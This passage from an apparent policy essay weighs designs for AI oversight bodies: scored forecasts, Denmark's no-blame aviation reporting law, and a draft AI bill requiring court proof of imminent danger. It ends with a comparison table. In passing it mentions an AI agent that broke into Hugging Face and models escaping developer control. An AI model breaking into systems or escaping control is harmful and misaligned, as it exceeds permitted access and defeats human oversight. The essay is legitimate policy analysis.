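These results are compatible with the earlier evidence that judging people by results makes them defensive, because the tournament scored people on many questions, so good and bad luck had a chance to even out. A minister who dismisses an evaluator over one disaster is judging by a single outcome, which even a careful evaluator can do little to control. Outcome scores would therefore be fair to an AI institute's staff only if they made many forecasts that could soon be checked. For example, they could predict whether a developer's next model will complete an attack that the current one failed to complete, or how long outside researchers will need to break a new safeguard.

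This approach would have limits. The forecasters in the tournament were volunteers with no careers at risk. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgments on tasks with a lot of randomness or political controversy, and sometimes made them worse. Forecasts about AI disasters involve both. Scores would also provide little information about the rarest and most serious dangers, and staff might neglect those in favor of questions that resolve quickly.

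### No-blame reporting

None of these designs would help much if staff hid their mistakes. Hudson writes in *Drawing the Line* that people in aviation may not report errors because they fear looking unprofessional, know their superiors don't want to hear about the problem, or fear prosecution for something only they have revealed. The air traffic body Eurocontrol, quoted by Moxon, said that unwarranted prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement.

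Denmark shows how much legal rules can affect safety reporting. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half its 1996 level. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes growing concern in 2000 that people were not reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together, because they feared punishment.

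In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make aviation reporting compulsory, require the aviation authority to keep reports confidential, and bar prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. Reports of problems during flights rose by more than 75 percent, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency. The authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 24 percent came from air traffic control, and these included a substantial number of events of a type nobody had reported before.

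These figures are impressive but hard to interpret. Denmark made reporting compulsory and removed punishment at the same time, so either change could have produced the increase. The increase may also have been only a partial recovery. If reports had still been at half their 1996 level, a 75 percent rise would have brought them to about 88 percent of it. The new reports from air traffic controllers are better evidence that the law exposed hidden problems.

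More reports also don't necessarily mean safer flights. The reports drew attention to private pilots who entered runways without permission, and the authority began a campaign against this in autumn 2002. Christensen counted 23 such cases in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The count may have risen at first because reporting improved, then fallen because pilots flew better. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, so people had not simply stopped filing them, but the runway counts are small.

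The main objection to no-blame reporting is that it weakens accountability. A careless pilot could file a report to escape punishment, and the public loses the right to read what happened. Denmark limited the damage by protecting only reports of events that might have affected safety but had not led to an accident, and the authority published anonymous summaries every year. Another argument for accepting weaker accountability is that punishment often falls on the wrong person. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work to argue that hindsight makes people focus on what an operator did wrong and overlook the conditions that made the mistake likely.

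At an AI institute, the rule could protect an evaluator who discovered that an old test had missed a dangerous ability. The evaluator would have to report the discovery but could not lose their job over the earlier mistake. The institute would remain answerable to ministers and Parliament, and the protection would not cover anyone who falsified a result.

Extending the system to developers would be harder. Anthropic proposes that developers report serious incidents to the government within 15 days, that the reports be exempt from public records laws, and that companies pay penalties for not reporting. Like Denmark's system, this would make reporting mandatory and confidential, but it doesn't promise immunity. Anonymous summaries would also work poorly in an industry with so few companies. Anyone reading about an agent that broke into Hugging Face would have known it was OpenAI's. And the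 law would have to define an incident, which can take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

### Proving danger in court

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. No other agency could suspend a model. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

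Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft bill, a court deciding whether to block a model would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

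The bill would put the burden of proof entirely on the government. Suppose the department thinks a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, well above the public's 10 percent threshold in the earlier example. If the judge required danger to be more likely than not, the model would stay on the market. The word "imminent" adds to the problem, because the evidence may become convincing only when there is little time left to act.

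Requiring a court order would also change whom people blame. If the court refused an order and a disaster followed, the department could blame the judge. If the department lost in public against a company's lawyers, everyone would see a false alarm. Both effects would make officials less willing to bring a case. A successful petition would give them some cover, since a judge would have agreed with them, but they would have to risk losing first.

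A good argument for involving a court is that federal judges have life tenure, so they needn't please the president, and they don't depend on developers for access to models. In June, for example, a judge could have asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. The bill therefore offers protection against arbitrary restrictions and against officials who restrict a model only to protect themselves. Hashim reads the bill as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch".

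One provision in the draft would push officials toward caution. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and an official who ignored such a report would find it hard to deny having known. But developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that it would be a serious problem.

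Anthropic's June framework contained options that would place the burden differently. One would let an agency act before a court ruled if a catastrophe was imminent, but the agency's order would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Another would let the agency act when a developer had failed to complete a required evaluation or had not given the evaluator enough time or access. Proving that a test never took place is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous, so developers would have a strong reason to produce the evidence.

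After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### The designs compared

| Design | Bias it corrects | Best evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review deadlines | Over-caution and delay | FDA reviews became faster, though staff also grew | Rushed approvals; officials may let the clock run out |
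| Reports on the cost of false alarms | Over-caution | Mostly theory | Developers' losses are easiest to count, which favors leniency |
| Secure terms and budgets | Leniency | More reviews by utility commissioners on longer terms | Bad officials are harder to remove |
| Legal access to models | Leniency | Weak; the AI Office's first months | Possible over-caution and less willing cooperation |
| Duty to publish or explain | Leniency and silence | 41 percent of clinical trials reported on time without fines | Bland reports; awkward tests never run |
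| Decision rules fixed before testing | Both | Far fewer positive heart trials after registration began | Outdated rules; staff hide behind the protocol |
| Separate bodies to measure and decide | Both | Little direct evidence | Each body can blame the other |
| Outside audit | Both | Randomized experiment with pollution auditors | Cost and delay; auditors may fear blame too |
| Scored forecasts | Both, and vague language | Randomized comparison in a forecasting tournament | Rare disasters go unscored |
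| No-blame reporting | Hidden mistakes | More Danish safety reports after the 2001 law | Less public information; some careless people escape punishment |
| Court approval for restrictions | Over-caution and arbitrary decisions | None yet for AI | Leniency, and action that comes too late |
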